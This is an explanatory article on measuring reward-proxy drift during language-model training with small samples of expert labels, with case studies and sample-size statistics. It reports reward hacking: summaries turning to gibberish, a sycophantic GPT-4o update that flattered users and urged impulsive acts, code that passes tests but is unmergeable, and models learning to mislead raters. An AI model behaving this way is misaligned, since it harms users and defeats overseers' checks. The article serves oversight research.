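# Using small samples of expert labels to track how far a reward proxy drifts during training

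## The proxy, the gold label and the gap between them

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an output, a procedure scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Training needs a score for every output, so the scoring has to be automatic. In a spot check, experts judge a small sample of the model's outputs at intervals during training, and the developers compare these judgements with the automatic scores for the same outputs.

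The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that turns prompts into outputs, and a checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training. The proxy is the automatic score, which may come from a learned reward model, a test suite for code, or another language model acting as grader. A gold label is a fresh expert judgement of one output, and is the best available measure of what the developers want.

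The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the three steps described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a reward model to predict them, and finally optimise the policy against the reward model's scores. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". The quality of this proxy varies a lot. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), three reward models agreed with a stronger reference model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of the same 5,000 pairs of outputs.

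The purpose of a reward model, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), is to avoid having to ask people about every output the policy generates. Human labels are expensive even when they are used only for measurement and not for training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave up on human labels because the effects were small, each estimate needed many labels, and they wanted estimates at many points along each run.

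### Why a rising score proves little

An output can earn a high proxy score because it is good or because the proxy errs in its favour, and training makes both kinds of output more common. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, distinguishes this problem, over-optimisation, from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In over-optimisation, the policy's proxy score improves on new prompts too, while the proxy becomes a worse measure of the goal, so testing on held-out prompts does not reveal the problem. The training run appears to be going well, as did the one behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

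*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model has three possible outputs for a prompt. Two are common, at 49% each, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has quality 0.4, but a spurious component in the proxy gives it the highest score. The proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it initially correlates positively with quality, and anyone who validated it on the starting model would probably approve it. The initial mean quality is 0.743. Under strong enough optimisation, the model produces the third output almost every time, and mean quality approaches 0.4.

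Quality can also improve before it falls. In a five-output case from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), true reward rises from 0.3085 to about 0.67 as optimisation of the proxy strengthens, then falls to 0.398. A second proxy in the same paper has its largest error on an output that is already common, and optimising that proxy lowers true reward from the start. In both cases, a developer who watched only the proxy would see its score rise.

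### Putting the proxy on the gold scale

Subtracting gold scores from proxy scores requires both to be on the same scale, and usually they are not. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, because adding ten to every score leaves every comparison unchanged.

Grader models often use the wrong scale, even when they rank answers correctly. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 means usable without edits, and a judge (a language model that scores outputs for evaluation) that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker, but it would pass none of them, while the worker would use three. Across 33 judge configurations and 4,501 real ratings, Lyu and Thompson found that every configuration ordered answers better than chance, yet the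 share of answers rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for workers with experience in the occupation.

The remedy is to fit a mapping f from proxy scores to gold scores, using outputs of the starting policy that have both a proxy score S and a gold label Y. The calibrated proxy, f(S), predicts the average Y at each score S. Isotonic regression, a common choice, fits the best mapping that never decreases as the proxy score rises. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to calibrate the scores of a jury of language models to those of expert panels, fitting on 300 panel scores of model diagnoses and 30 of ward diagnoses. This made the average offset zero by construction, but the calibrated scores bunched together near the top of the scale. Isotonic regression can overfit when there are few distinct score values, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate*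 (2026) found that Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with only two parameters, was the most robust default.

Calibration corrects the scale of a judge's scores but leaves plenty of error in individual ones. After calibration, the scores from Lyu and Thompson's judges had almost no average bias but explained at most 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings. Some of the unexplained variance is noise in the ratings, since each answer had only one rater.

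With f fixed at the start, the proxy–gold gap at checkpoint t is

gap(t) = mean of f(S) − mean of Y, both over the outputs of checkpoint t.

A positive gap means the proxy overstates quality. In the three-output case, isotonic regression cannot give the top-scoring output a lower value than the next-highest one, so it pools the two and assigns both 0.88. At the start, the calibrated mean equals true quality at 0.743, so the gap is zero. Once the policy produces only the rare output, the calibrated mean is 0.88 and true quality is 0.40, so the gap is 0.48.

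This kind of gap opens when the policy moves to scores where the mapping had little data or a poor fit, or when it finds new kinds of output that are of lower quality at the same score. Noise in the proxy is not enough to open one. If training only made high-scoring outputs more common, and average quality at each score stayed the same, an exact mapping would stay exact. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, stress that a gap can open even with identical prompts, because a changed policy writes different responses and the scorer may be biased towards their style. They calibrated a judge on one policy's answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and tested the mapping on other policies. The mapping held for three of them, but for a deliberately unhelpful one the average of Y − f(S), which is the gap with its sign reversed, was −0.31.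 Their reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment tests the procedure but provides little evidence about human judgement.

### What a check can estimate

The average gap is the natural figure to report first, since developers can use it to judge how much of the apparent progress to discount. It is one of four quantities that a check might measure, and a sample that works well for measuring one may work badly for another.

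Developers may care more about how much the gap has changed since the start. A mapping fitted to a few hundred labels has some error, and subtracting the starting gap removes whatever part of that error stays constant. But the starting gap will always be zero if it is computed on the same labels used to fit an isotonic mapping, whatever the true gap is. Landesberg and Narayan avoid this by splitting the labels into parts and scoring each part with a mapping fitted on the others.

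A small average gap can also hide a large one among the top-scoring outputs. Suppose the calibrated proxy scores the top 5% of outputs 0.40 too high and gets the rest right. The average gap is only 0.02, but further training will push the policy toward outputs like those in the top 5%.

The rate of serious failures is the share of outputs whose gold score falls below some floor, or which contain a defect that nobody would accept. This rate can rise with little change in the mean. If one output in a hundred drops from 0.7 to 0, the mean falls by 0.007, which no modest sample will detect. In ordinary data too, a small average error can accompany a large error in a rate. One of Lyu and Thompson's judges was off by 0.12 on average on a nine-point scale, but overstated the share of acceptable answers by 17.3 percentage points.

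### The measurement by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The familiar shape of the gap comes from a study by Gao and colleagues that used no human graders. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They held out a tenth of the labels for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies alone and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models, after shifting every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

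They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n leaves the policy untouched, draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To measure how far each had gone they used KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n it has a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 units (nats) at n = 1,000. KL divergence grows roughly as the square of a small movement, so they worked with its square root, d. The gold score, as a gain over the start, followed

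- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method.

In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, before β has had much effect. The loss term grows with the square of d, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning bends more slowly because a logarithm grows slowly. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this second form cannot be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

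The proxy scores kept climbing, roughly in proportion to d at larger distances, though no simple curve fitted them well. If the proxy score rises along the straight line αd, then at the peak of the best-of-n gold curve it has gained exactly twice as much as the gold score. Half of the apparent improvement is therefore false even when the policy is at its best, so a gap between the two scores does not prove that quality has begun to fall.

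Scores for single outputs are much noisier than these averages. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of ten was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of a hundred was about a tornado, and it scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. The top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

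Larger proxies, trained on the same amount of data, had smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so policy size mattered little. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar result, so KL divergence cannot be used to compare the risk of overoptimization across methods.

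These results all depend on a synthetic gold standard. The proxies learned from the gold model's labels, and all the models shared an architecture, so their errors may resemble one another in ways that human and machine errors do not. Gao and colleagues also point out that the set-up leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people intend. The shape of the curves is good evidence about reward models, but the values of α and β are not estimates for any human panel.

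Later work has mostly continued to use models instead of experts for the gold labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as gold labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) rechecked its proxies on the policy's own outputs every 50 training steps, which was practical because the gold labels came from two models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the best attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons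 to 300,000 raises the best attainable gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

Human ratings support the beginning of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing human ratings of summaries, translations and stories to predict how quality changes as selection by a proxy gets stronger. Their approximation is Ad + Bd², where d is the square root of the KL divergence. When B is negative, this is the best-of-n curve. A depends on how closely proxy and human ratings move together on average. B depends on how that relationship curves towards the extremes, so two proxies with the same correlation can lead to different outcomes. They checked the approximation only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, which is less than the 0.19 that comes from picking the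 better of two outputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a training run has ten checkpoints, the first of which is the starting policy. At each checkpoint, the developers draw 50,000 outputs and score them all with the proxy, and experts give gold labels to 200 of them. The whole run therefore has 2,000 labels for 500,000 outputs, or one in 250. Gold scores run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The developers use the labels from the first checkpoint to fit the mapping f.

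At the start, the proxy and the gold score have a correlation of 0.6. If their relation is linear, the calibrated proxy accounts for 36% of the variance in gold scores. The calibrated proxy has a standard deviation of 0.15, and its error on a single output has a standard deviation of 0.20. This is a fairly good proxy. The best of Lyu and Thompson's calibrated judges accounts for 8.5% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29.

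The developers will tolerate a gap of 0.05 between the mean calibrated proxy score and mean true quality. Suppose both means begin at 0.55. By checkpoint 6, the calibrated proxy averages 0.70 and true quality 0.67, so the gap of 0.03 is within the limit. By checkpoint 10, the calibrated proxy has risen to 0.76 while true quality has fallen to 0.66. The gap is now 0.10, twice the limit, and the policy is slightly worse than it was at checkpoint 6.

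## Cases in which expert checks and proxy scores disagreed

The ten-checkpoint run is a made-up example, and most of the measurements it is based on used models in place of people. In the three cases below, people judged the outputs and found the automatic scores too high. The oldest is the only one in which researchers deliberately varied how hard they optimised, to see when the scores and human judgments would diverge.

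### Summaries optimised to different strengths

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained their reward model on paid labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. The difference between the model's scores for two summaries is the predicted log odds that people will prefer one to the other. If one summary scores one unit higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, according to the model. The researchers could therefore compare these predictions with real choices without fitting a separate mapping from scores to preferences.

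The test used an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, to train a range of policies. The reward included a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, and a smaller penalty let a policy move further from that model to raise its score. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posts' authors had written.

Labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, their preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. Stiennon and colleagues plotted this as a curve, but did not state in the text where the decline began or how many comparisons were behind each point. The KL divergences they list narrow down the location a little. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy they finally adopted was trained against a later reward model and was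 18 nats from its starting point. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A policy trained against the early reward model wrote gibberish at 250 nats from its starting point. If the two reward models failed at similar distances, the collapse came between 18 and 250 nats, though labeller preference may have peaked before 18.

The gibberish summaries repeated the same misspellings, three question marks and a closing plea for help, but still gave the rough gist of each post. One poster had summarized his post as wanting to learn gymnastics, and the policy wrote of a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. Anybody would notice this after reading two or three outputs. A check with careful sampling is needed earlier, when the summaries still read normally and the score has only begun to overstate their quality.

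Agreement rates in the same paper suggest that the problem would have been hard to detect from the reward model's accuracy alone. The larger of the two final reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with a labeller on 69.7% of pairs when both summaries came from a model of the same size before reinforcement learning, and on 62.3% when both came from the policy afterwards. Labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, with a standard error of about six points on the second figure. Good summaries by the same policy may be harder to rank, so the reward model's lower agreement is not clear evidence of drift. The evidence against ROUGE, an older automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, is clearer. Its agreement with labellers dropped from about 57% on the starting model's outputs to about 50%, or chance level, on the policy's.

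A fall in human preference could also mean that the labellers had become stricter. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included the same comparison in most batches, between human-written summaries and those from a baseline model without reinforcement learning. The preference rate in this comparison stayed roughly constant.

Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward models on about 65,000 comparisons, more than 8,000 of which were between two summaries written by policies trained against an earlier reward model. They also kept the KL penalty, although in experiments by Gao and colleagues such a penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

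### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025, finished the next day, and started withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is the fullest record of the checks before launch.

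The proxy in this case was a weighted mixture of reward signals. OpenAI says that when choosing them it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. For this update it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the feedback signal probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed the new signal.

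Before launch the model went through several kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Safety evaluations looked mostly at the harm a malicious user could do.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
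- Experts inside the company spent time talking to the model, in what staff informally called "vibe checks".

Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, the offline evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no evaluation in the launch process measured it. With only the testers' impressions as grounds for holding back the update, OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later described that as "the wrong call".

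The A/B test was weak evidence on the point in dispute because one of its measures was the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to please users should do well on both, so agreement between them gives little reassurance about either.

The testers were more independent of the reward, but their findings were hard to use. Unlike gold labelling of a sample, what OpenAI calls "spot checks" let testers explore the model as they saw fit, without drawing outputs at random or scoring them. OpenAI does not say how many people took part or how many conversations they had. Nobody could calculate from these checks how common or severe the odd behaviour was, or whether the previous version had it too. The people making the decision had to weigh figures against the testers' impressions.

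Expert scores on 200 outputs might have stopped the launch, but only with the right question on the scoring form. Experts who rate answers for accuracy and usefulness can give a high mark to an answer that is accurate and useful but also fawning. An open question about whether anything seemed wrong would have had a better chance of revealing the problem, especially if the same experts had also answered it for the old version's outputs without knowing which version produced each one.

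By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and give spot checks more weight.

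### Code that passes its tests

Unlike a reward model or a count of thumbs-up ratings, a test suite runs the code and checks whether the results are correct, so a language model can't raise its score with persuasive wording. But the tests leave out much of what a project's maintainers want from a contribution.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares test results with expert review on a small set of coding tasks. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent, a program in which a language model (here Claude 3.7 Sonnet) edits files and runs commands. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average and had written tests for their solutions. The agent did not see these tests, and it passed all of a task's tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its proposed changes, one per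 task, and judged that none could be merged into the project's code without substantial extra work.

Only four of the 15 changes had passed the tests, so that result is weaker evidence against the tests than it sounds. One of the four had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of the four acceptable. Four changes are also too few to estimate precisely how often passing changes are fit to merge. If a third were, reviewers would still reject all four about one time in five. The reviewers were METR staff, who may apply a project's standards differently from the people who run it.

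For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project. They came from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. They reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests. METR did not tell them whether each change came from a model or a person, though they may sometimes have guessed.

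The reviewers also received 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. An expert's rejection therefore does not prove that an output is bad. Some rejections reflect differences of taste or changing standards, and some reflect the set-up, in which maintainers reviewed old problems without their usual automatic checks.

The estimated gap between passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers depends heavily on how much one adjusts for maintainers also rejecting some human-written code. The published gaps imply that, averaged over the five models, about 58% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. METR counted attempts that failed the tests as rejections. In a side check of 31 such failures, covering 27 problems, maintainers found valid solutions to only one problem.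 METR then divided the acceptance rate by 0.68, so that human-written code would score 100%. This raises the 23% to about 33% and shrinks the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The standard error treats the 68% as exact, although it comes from just 47 reviews. Varying the 68% across its margin of error, from roughly 55% to 81%, would put the gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points, so the tests overstate acceptability on any of these figures.

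Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems, and METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the standard. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, with Sphinx at 23.3. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference between them could come from the project, the maintainer or both.

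The important question for a training run is whether such a gap grows, and the evidence that it does is thin. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend.

Even a firm trend of this kind would not show that passing the tests had become less predictive of maintainers' acceptance. Suppose maintainers accept 40% of passing changes from every model. The gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate is then 30 points for a model that passes 50% of the time and 48 points for one that passes 80% of the time. A calibrated proxy would count each pass as 0.4 and show no gap for either model, so only a fall in the 40% acceptance rate would be drift.

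Both studies used the tests as a benchmark, and METR did not follow any model through training. It advised people who forecast AI progress to treat benchmark scores as one piece of evidence among several. But developers do use tests of this kind as rewards, and METR warned in 2025 that pushing up such scores could encourage models to exploit the tests without making them more useful in practice.

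### Which disagreements reach print

In each case, people could consider something that the automatic score left out or had not been exposed to. Maintainers could read the documentation, and labellers could recognise a garbled sentence that earned a high reward. OpenAI's testers had the hardest job, because a sycophantic answer can look good on its own, and they noticed a change but did not identify it. None of the three cases includes a series of gold labels from successive checkpoints of a single run, so they don't show how early such a series would have revealed the drift.

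Published cases are a biased sample of what happens when experts check a proxy, because a failure is reported only if somebody notices it. Training can also teach a model to mislead its raters, so an output can fool both the proxy and the experts. Nobody can report that failure until the harm appears elsewhere. A collection of published cases will therefore make expert review look more dependable than it is.

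False alarms are just as hard to count. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it does not say how often testers felt that one of the others was slightly off. Their warning in April was a strong signal if they had never felt this before, but if they felt it every time, the warning carried almost no information and launching despite it was more reasonable than it now appears. In hindsight the warning looks like a strong signal, but a single correct warning is consistent with either possibility.

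There is also a bias in the other direction, because checks in which experts and the proxy agree are less interesting to report, which would make disagreement look more common than it is. The figures from Stiennon and colleagues and from METR are less affected by these problems than the OpenAI episode, because both groups set out to compare people's judgments with an automatic score and reported rates over many outputs. However, METR had already seen signs of a gap when it began the larger study. To learn how often expert checks miss a real fault or raise a false alarm, a developer would have to record every check, including the uneventful ones, and compare the results with what each model did after release.

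## How many labels a random check needs

Some missed faults and false alarms are due to sampling chance, and developers can calculate how often to expect them before any expert labeling. In a simple random sample, every output of a checkpoint has the same chance of selection. The average gold score in such a sample has no systematic bias, unlike the average over outputs testers sought out, but any single sample will still miss the true mean by some amount. A few hundred labels are enough to measure average quality fairly well, but they provide very little information about failures that occur once in a thousand outputs.

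### The margin of error on an average

Suppose gold scores have standard deviation σ, and experts label n outputs drawn independently. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the n scores has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root of this, σ/√n, is the standard error, or the typical distance between a sample mean and the true mean. With a couple of hundred labels, sample means roughly follow a normal distribution, and 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The margin of error is therefore

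1.96σ/√n.

In the ten-checkpoint example, σ is 0.25 and n is 200, so the margin is about ±0.035. Halving it takes four times as many labels, or 800. The size of the pool hardly matters, because 200 labels from 50,000 outputs give about the same margin as 200 from five million. The form of the label matters more. If experts only pass or fail each output, σ can be as high as 0.5, which would widen the margin to ±0.069.

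Since the developers can average the calibrated proxy over all 50,000 outputs, nearly all the sampling error in the proxy–gold gap comes from the gold labels. At checkpoint 10 the true gap is 0.10, and a typical sample would give an interval of about 0.065 to 0.135, entirely above the tolerated limit of 0.05. At checkpoint 6 the true gap is 0.03, and a typical interval would be −0.005 to 0.065, so the developers could not tell whether the gap was zero or already over the limit. Error in the mapping f makes both intervals somewhat wider.

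### Detecting a change between checkpoints

To compare two checkpoints, we subtract one noisy mean from another. With n independent labels per checkpoint, the difference has variance 2σ²/n, so its standard error is 0.025 when each checkpoint has 200 labels.

The usual test reports a change when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed. A true change of exactly that size would cross the threshold only half the time. To catch it 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The smallest change δ that the test can reliably detect is then 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

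n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a general version of this formula for comparing language models. For a change of 0.05, the formula gives about 393 labels at each checkpoint. With 200 labels at each, the developers would detect that change only 52% of the time, and the change would have to be 0.07 for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that automatic scores can reduce the number of labels needed by roughly the share of the variance in gold scores that the automatic scores explain.

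In the example, 200 labels at the start and 200 at checkpoint 6 will almost certainly show the 0.12 rise in true quality between them. Detecting the 0.01 fall between checkpoints 6 and 10 with 80% power would take about 9,800 labels at each checkpoint, nearly five times the budget for the whole run. The developers can therefore find out that the proxy overstates quality by 0.10 but be unable to tell that the policy has passed its peak.

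The choice of 80% power is only a convention. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that anyone who regards a miss as worse than a false alarm should choose a higher power and use more questions. Raising the power to 90% increases the number of labels needed from 393 to 526. These figures assume one comparison planned in advance, since checking the same run repeatedly produces more false alarms.

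### Using the same prompts twice

Some of the difference between two checkpoints comes from the prompts, because the policy appears to have improved if the later sample happens to contain easier ones. The developers can remove much of this noise by giving both checkpoints the same prompts and averaging the per-prompt differences. If r is the correlation between the gold scores of the two outputs for a prompt, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − r), and the developers need 393 × (1 − r) prompts. At r = 0.5 that is 197 prompts, each with one labelled output from each checkpoint. If r is zero, using the same prompts does not reduce the number needed. The developers can estimate r from their first two checkpoints.

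On benchmarks, two models' scores on the same questions often have a correlation near 0.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's scores, or about half what independent samples would give. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, pairing reduces the difference a typical comparison needs for significance from 11 percentage points to 8. Most of these benchmarks use tests or answer keys for grading, so expert scores on open-ended writing could have a different correlation.

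Much of the remaining noise comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Wang recommends averaging several answers per question, which cuts the HumanEval figure further, to between 2 and 4 points. When comparing two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, and the difference between the runs rose from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

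That advice suits automatic marking, where another answer costs only computing time. An expert has to read every extra answer. Suppose the developers have N labels for each checkpoint and spend K of them on each prompt, so that they cover N/K prompts. Let ω² be the variance across prompts in the true change, and s² the variance among one checkpoint's outputs for the same prompt. The variance of the estimated change is

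(Kω² + 2s²)/N.

A random check needs the fewest labels when the expert labels one answer per prompt (K = 1). Labeling an answer to a new prompt is at least as useful as labeling a second answer to an old one, unless reading the prompt takes up most of the expert's time.

Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint makes the comparison between checkpoints more precise, but not the estimate of quality at any one of them. If the 200 prompts are unrepresentative, they stay that way for the whole run, and the experts never see a fault that appears only on other prompts. The developers also have to keep the repeated prompts out of training. A reasonable compromise is to repeat some prompts and draw the rest afresh at each checkpoint.

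### Several outputs from one prompt

Outputs that share a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between two outputs from the same prompt, and the sample has m outputs per prompt, the variance of the mean is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent outputs. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With ρ = 0.5, 200 outputs drawn as four from each of 50 prompts have a design effect of 2.5. They are worth 80 independent outputs, and the margin of error widens from ±0.035 to ±0.055. The similarity that helps in a paired comparison is a drawback here, because the luck of an easy or hard prompt cancels out when the developers subtract one checkpoint from another and accumulates when they average within one.

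The group of correlated items can be larger than a single prompt. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem by changing names and numbers in a template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates, with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. The correlation between variants of the same problem was about 0.74. It was only about 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software project, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random.

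Ignoring the grouping makes a check look more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated without grouping, so the questions provided only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. In Qiu's ten-template samples, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a standard fix, raised this to 85%. For coding tasks from two projects, intervals made by resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time, since two projects provide almost no information about how much projects differ. Widening the intervals using a correlation estimated from other data raised the rate to at least 93% for both kinds of sample. In a training run, labels from earlier checkpoints could be used to estimate that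 correlation.

Kaplan's test for changes in a model's behaviour avoids this mistake. It has 30 questions on self-interest, each in six paraphrases, and the error calculation treats each question as one independent unit. For a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, the test could reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points. For models that gave it 85% or 63% of the time, whose answers therefore varied more, the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points.

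### Failures that occur rarely

Suppose a serious failure, such as a dangerous instruction in a medical answer, occurs in a fraction p of outputs. Each independent draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). The table shows the results, rounded up, and the chances with 200 labels (a single checkpoint) and 2,000 labels (the budget for the whole run).

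| True failure rate | Labels for a 95% chance of one sighting | Chance that 200 labels include one | Chance that 2,000 labels include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2% | 18% |

The same formula gives the highest plausible failure rate after a sample with no failures. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p for small p, that rate p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give the rule for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and urge surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

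After 200 labels with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 750 of the checkpoint's 50,000 outputs. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty random samples of 200 would contain no failures. The 1.5% is an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the same calculation to assign frequencies to side effects that did not appear in trials, which can make those effects look more common than they are.

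If all 2,000 labels in the run were clean, the ceiling on the failure rate would fall to 0.15%, assuming the rate had stayed constant. Training changes the policy, so clean labels from checkpoint 2 are weak evidence about checkpoint 10. The rule also assumes that experts recognise every failure they read.

Taking several outputs from each prompt can hurt the detection of rare failures more than it hurts estimates of averages. Suppose the policy always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. The chance of seeing a failure is 87% with one output from each of 200 prompts, but 39% with four outputs from each of 50 prompts.

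### Intervals near zero

For a failure rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), and the usual normal approximation substitutes the observed rate for p. This approximation is inaccurate when failures are rare. If the sample contains no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the 95% interval contains only zero. With two failures in 200, the interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, so it includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is too low. If the true rate is 1%, about 13% of samples of 200 contain no failures, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 86% of the time.

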